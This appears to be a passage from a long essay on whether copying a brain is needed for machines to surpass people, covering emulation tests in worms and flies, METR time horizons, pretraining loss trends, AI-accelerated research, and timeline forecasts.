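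In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Versions with very different synapses and ion channels produced almost identical rhythms, so a model can match the circuit's rhythm even if its values for these properties are wrong. A model of a whole brain has far more values to set.

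Additional evidence can narrow the possibilities. In the example above, researchers could inject a current directly into B. If B's response showed that its excitability was 6, the strength of the synapse would have to be 2. Using large simulated networks, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar found that wiring alone often doesn't determine the activity, but that recording a small subset of the neurons can be enough to predict the rest. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* gives this as a reason to combine wiring maps with recordings.

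Knowing what a circuit is for can help too. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model of the fly's visual system with the real wiring but random values for everything else. The model correctly predicted whether cells respond to light or dark, but was poor at predicting which direction of motion they respond to most. Training it on a visual task made those predictions accurate. Training a model without the detailed wiring didn't work well either.

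This is encouraging for simulating human brains, because doctors can record a few of a brain's neurons but nobody can record them all. But in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations, the model and the network it copied followed the same kind of equations, so only the values in those equations were unknown. If a real brain also relies on signals that the model leaves out, as the worm's does, recording a few more neurons may only help researchers find the best values for a model that still lacks those signals.

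### What a convincing test would be

Zanichelli and colleagues say the field still has no standard way to judge an emulation. They want tests that go beyond forecasting activity to include behaviour and responses to deliberate interference. The experiments on worms and flies suggest what a convincing test would involve:

- **New predictions.** The modellers fix every number in the model before anyone chooses the experiments, so they can't tune it to the answers.
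- **Interference.** The testers switch neurons on and off in the living animal, and the model has to predict the effects on both activity and behaviour. Models that agree under normal conditions for different reasons are likely to disagree here.
- **Scrambled versions.** The modellers repeat the test with shuffled wiring and with another species' wiring, but with the same training. If these do as well, the success doesn't come from the animal's brain.
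- **A fair margin of error.** The testers allow for the living animal's own variability, and check that the model beats a simple guess.
- **Change over time.** The model has to learn, get hungry and recover as the animal does.

No model of any animal has passed all five tests. Shiu and colleagues' fly model comes closest. They adjusted only one number, tested the model's predictions by activating and silencing neurons in living flies, and checked that the model failed when its wiring was shuffled. But they tested only feeding and cleaning behavior, and the model can't learn.

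The worm is the obvious animal to try simulating. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating its neurons to learn how each one responds to its inputs, and then simulating all of the worm's behaviour. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

A copy of a particular individual would have to pass one more test: it should match that animal better than it matches others of the same species. Flies are suitable for this test because even genetically identical flies have different habits that last for days, such as a preference for turning left or right. A model built from the brain of a fly that prefers to turn left should also turn left more often, and the modellers should not know the fly's preference when they build it.

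## Whether machines will pass human level, and whether they need a copied brain to do it

Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram forty years ago, and nobody has yet made a working copy of the worm. Over the same period, engineers took computers from beating club players at chess to helping Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, all without a wiring diagram to follow. If progress continues at anything like that rate, people may find out whether machines can surpass them at everything long before anyone copies a brain.

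### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

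*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

*P* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's *50 percent time horizon*, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *P* is one half. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a 2-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 32-hour one. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

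The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
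| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 196 days, which means it grew 3.6-fold a year. METR's doubling time is 131 days if the trend starts in 2023, and 89 days if it starts in 2024. A horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, is 7.4 doublings beyond that of Opus 4.6. Models would reach it in late 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in autumn 2028 if it doubles every 131 days, and in early 2030 if it doubles every 196 days.

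In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low.

The newest time-horizon estimates are also the least certain, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the best models. It had 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

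Two re-analyses support the trend in METR's time horizons more than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but that the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

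### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which is rarely true of employees' work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares these benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. For the best models of September 2026, he extrapolates an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes in real work. When he uses the same models for both the benchmark and company figures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

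An 80 percent standard is harsh on real work, though, because some requests are impossible. If 15 percent of the jobs employees assign can't be done as stated, a model has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam's benchmark figure is also an extrapolation beyond the range that METR considered reliable. Neither point seems enough to explain a thirtyfold difference, and METR found in follow-up work that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

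METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that on one task models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and that on another they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs as "borderline above the bar", while the best models a year earlier were clearly below it.

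### A faster fall in prediction error

Another measure needs no tasks at all. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its *loss* is the average penalty for its predictions:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. This model's perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

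*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to those results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2 percent a year to falling 14 percent. A speed-up is surprising because each tenfold increase in computing normally reduces loss by less than the last.

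In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president described the model behind the jump as two years of research arriving at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than GPT-4's almost three years earlier. This flat stretch makes the later slope look steeper. If loss had fallen evenly since late 2022, it would have dropped about 0.05 a year, and the recent slope would be roughly three times that rate instead of seven. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the kink is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't exclude it, since OpenAI used only a small sample of text.

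Loss also misses a great deal, including the effects of reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). In 2026, by contrast, loss has broken its trend but two capability indexes haven't. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use long outputs to reason. A model that is better at predicting single tokens may not be proportionately better at reasoning with thousands of them.

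OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that it solved its pretraining problems, but weaker evidence that AI progress as a whole has sped up sevenfold.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Better evidence of acceleration would come from AI doing research that used to need people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a person decided which experiments to run and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That is about a tenfold increase in ten months, so the best model of December 2025 was probably about a quarter as efficient as the best expert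 attempts.

This seems to conflict with the TASTE results, in which the best models barely beat chance at picking the better of two research proposals. The results probably differ because a model in *TasteVal* sees how each experiment turned out before it chooses the next, while a model comparing two proposals sees no outcomes. Models may therefore be excellent at guiding research that produces measurable results every few hours but still poor at deciding which research is worth starting.

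According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace continues. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

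Cotra also estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Capability depends on computing as well as ideas, so doubling overall progress would take ideas arriving two to three times as fast. Testing ideas takes computing too. Suppose the rate of new ideas is proportional to

√(research labour × experimental computing)

If experimental computing grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the nine to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the rate rises with the square root of labour. If labour mattered less, and the rate rose only with its cube root, doubling the rate would take 8 times the labour and tripling it would take 27 times.

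A tenfold increase in effective labour that only doubles progress fits Chollet's view that other inputs become bottlenecks. But doubling progress is still a large gain from machines that fail at many office tasks. Neither observation establishes whether the gains will compound. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the shrinking supply of easy ideas makes it harder.

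### What could slow progress down

Sales of AI computing power are growing more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Some recent gains also came from changes that developers can't repeat. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of capability, beginning around the time that developers introduced reasoning models and spent much more on reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1 percent of its training budget to 50 percent can't increase that share fiftyfold again.

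Human-written text is also limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3 had already used about 15 trillion tokens, one twentieth of the stock. If the largest training runs doubled their data every year, they would reach the limit after a little over four years, in 2028. The shortage hasn't stopped progress yet, since OpenAI's loss fell fastest in the year the shortage might have begun. Models can also practise on problems that a program checks, which needs no new human text.

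Physical experiments are a firmer limit on speed. If it takes a five-year trial to find out whether a drug is safe, a model can't learn the result any sooner. People have to wait too, so the delay doesn't keep them ahead, but it could mean that machines surpass them in medicine or farming long after they do in mathematics.

### Whether learning from people stops at human level

Evidence from chess counts against the common argument that a system trained on human work can at best equal the people it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on games between players rated no higher than 1,000. The model played at a rating of about 1,500 when it always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability. Under the Elo formula, a 500-point lead gives an expected score of about 95 percent.

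The reason is that players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40 percent of weak players find the best move, and the other 60 percent split evenly among six bad ones. Each bad move then gets only 10 percent, so a model that has learned these percentages and picks the most popular move gets the position right every time.

This works only when players make different mistakes. If most players share a misconception, the most popular move is wrong, and a model that copies them repeats the error. In the same study, models trained on stronger players' games didn't surpass them in this way, perhaps because those players made fewer random mistakes for the model to average out.

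Reinforcement learning removes even that ceiling where answers can be checked, because training then rewards success rather than resemblance to people. AlphaZero used no human games, and Claude can't have copied its counterexample to the invariant subspace problem from a mathematician, since none had found it. The argument for a ceiling remains plausible for judging novels or choosing research directions, where human opinion supplies both the examples and the reward.

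### What researchers and forecasters expect

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers in late 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents had all published in six leading AI conferences and journals. One question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

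The survey asked other respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the wording. The survey is also three years old, and its respondents hadn't seen reasoning models or the mathematical proofs of 2026.

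Specialist forecasters now expect much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, the most bullish of them had given this a 50 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028. Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in 2025 that fixed weights were a major obstacle, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

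These forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. Cotra's January forecast was too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, and later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. Their new date also relies on METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which METR wouldn't be surprised to find anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Even a correct date would leave the claim about every domain open, because an AI that outperforms human researchers wouldn't necessarily outperform people at other work, such as plumbing.

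### The brain as a yardstick for computing

Before there were trends like these to extrapolate, forecasters often used the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough attempt. It asks what a computer would need to do the brain's *tasks*, which may be much less than an emulation would need. One of its methods multiplies three quantities:

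- **Synapses:** 10^14 to 10^15.
- **Spikes reaching each synapse:** 0.1 to 1 a second.
- **Operations for each of those spikes:** 1 to 100.

Carlsmith's estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain's performance on tasks range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

Physics also sets an upper limit on the brain's computing speed. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than about 7 × 10^21 operations a second.

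Cotra built a forecast on these figures in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. One of its yardsticks is the computing that a brain does while a person grows up:

- 30 years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds.
- 9.5 × 10^8 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = about 10^24 FLOP.

With Carlsmith's range, this total could be anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. For comparison, training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The other large figures are outside estimates.

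| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Language models became useful for a wide range of work when their training computation was within a factor of about 20 of the brain's lifetime total, which is very close for an estimate that could have been wrong by many orders of magnitude. But GPT-4 couldn't do everything a 30-year-old can, as it should have if 10^24 FLOP were enough. Language models learn far less from each example than a child does, and the lifetime total leaves out the evolution that shaped the child's brain. Cotra gave the lifetime yardstick only about 5 percent of the weight in her forecast. Her other yardsticks, including one based on all the computation in the history of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP,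 pushed her median date for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution to around 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that biology-based forecasts of human-level AI provide very little information, because the computing a machine needs depends on its algorithms, which may be much better or much worse than the brain's. Moravec's forecast in *Mind Children* supports this objection. He estimated that human-level AI would take about 10^13 operations a second and expected it to run on supercomputers by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but nobody had software that could give it human-level intelligence.

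A single AI chip can now do about 10^15 operations a second, so Carlsmith's estimate suggests that raw speed stopped being the obstacle some years ago. The estimate is reasonable evidence that people can afford enough hardware, but it can't be used to predict when they will find the right way to train AI on it.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Engineers who think AI doesn't need a copied brain often cite flight. People watched birds for centuries and failed to fly by flapping. Aeroplanes succeeded with fixed wings and propellers, and they now fly faster, higher and with far heavier loads than any bird. Aviation got this far even though biologists still can't build a working sparrow.

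The analogy shows that a machine can beat an animal at something without copying how the animal does it, but it doesn't show that intelligence is like flight. The Wright brothers could measure lift and drag in a wind tunnel, but nobody has an equivalent theory of intelligence that predicts whether a design will work before someone trains it. Aeroplanes also haven't surpassed birds in every domain, since no aircraft can land on a twig, live on seeds, heal a damaged wing and reproduce.

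Aviation did take some ideas from birds. Wilbur Wright thought of twisting a glider's wings to control it after watching how buzzards balance. AI has taken ideas from brains in the same way. Artificial neurons are a drastic simplification of real ones, and the first networks to do well at recognising photographs drew on findings about the visual cortex. Copying a few principles proved very useful in both fields, and neither needed to copy a whole bird or brain.

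Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, adds that attempts to build aeroplanes failed for so long simply because engines were too weak for their weight, and that powered flight followed soon after engines improved. On this view, computing power plays the part of the engine, and the brain's complexity is no better a guide to the difficulty of AI than a bird's complexity was to the difficulty of flight. The Earth Simulator is a problem for this comparison, since it had enough computing power by Moravec's estimate and still didn't think. The comparison holds up better if we use Carlsmith's higher estimate and count the computation needed for training as well as running.

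### Whether a copied brain could come first

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued the opposite in *The Age of Em* (2016). He compared the brain to a huge old program that nobody understands. To run such a program on a new machine, companies often write an emulator for the old hardware instead of rewriting the program, and Hanson expected people to transfer intelligence to computers the same way.

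He also thought ordinary AI research was slow. Experienced researchers typically told him that their own subfields had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in the past 20 years. At that rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years. Emulation needed only better scanners, better models of cells and cheaper computers, which he expected within roughly a century.

Hanson's comparison was reasonable on the evidence he had, but it assumed that each subfield would keep progressing separately at its old pace. Instead, one method, training large networks on large amounts of data, advanced translation, programming, mathematics and vision together. The parts needed for emulation have improved, but no one has yet copied the worm. Hanson could still be right about the order if AI stalled for decades short of human level, since emulation doesn't depend on anyone discovering how intelligence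 works.

Schons guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s if a small animal is emulated first, or 20 to 50 years after that. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to beat people at every task at about the same time, in 2047. AI comes clearly first, by two decades or more, only in the more recent forecasts.

AI is also one of the main reasons that emulation is getting closer. Neural networks now trace neurons through brain images and have made proofreading up to 84 times faster, so human-level AI would help to build a copied brain, but it couldn't speed up every step. Neurons grown in a dish take weeks or months to mature, brain tissue needs weeks of chemical treatment, and researchers would have to watch a copied mouse learn before they risked destroying a human brain to scan it. Most of these steps have to happen in sequence, so a gap of several years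 between human-level AI and the first human emulation seems more likely than one year, which would be very fast. If AI improves at all quickly in that time, machines will be well beyond human level before the first person is copied.

The copy would also be expensive. Storing the synapses of the cortex alone takes about 1,300 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 16,000 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per chip, an hour of thought would cost about $32,000, or 160 times the rate of a professional who charges $200 an hour. Newer chips have several times as much memory, and compression might reduce the cost further, but a language model that needs only 8 or 16 chips would still be far cheaper, so employers would have little reason to choose the copy for ordinary work. The copy would be especially valuable for being a particular person, with that person's memories and values,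 and it would have to be accurate enough to preserve them.

### What failing to copy the brain would show

The lack of a copied human brain by 2026 is not evidence for or against the claim that machines can surpass people in every domain. Just imaging a human brain would occupy tens of thousands of microscopes for a decade, so the lack of a copy is about equally likely whether or not the claim is true.

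Failure to simulate a brain would start to matter for AI if its cause applied to other machines too. If researchers measured a small animal's brain completely, simulated it down to the molecules, and still couldn't predict the animal's behavior, that would be a reason to take Penrose's non-computable physics more seriously, and it would weaken Chalmers's emulation argument. The failures so far have more ordinary causes, such as neuropeptides that the worm's wiring diagram leaves out. Even a more fundamental failure wouldn't invalidate a proof that a machine has already found.

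Successfully copying a brain would be much stronger evidence about what machines can do than failing to copy one, because a working copy of one ordinary person would prove that a machine can have all of that person's mental abilities. It wouldn't prove that a machine can surpass the best people at everything.
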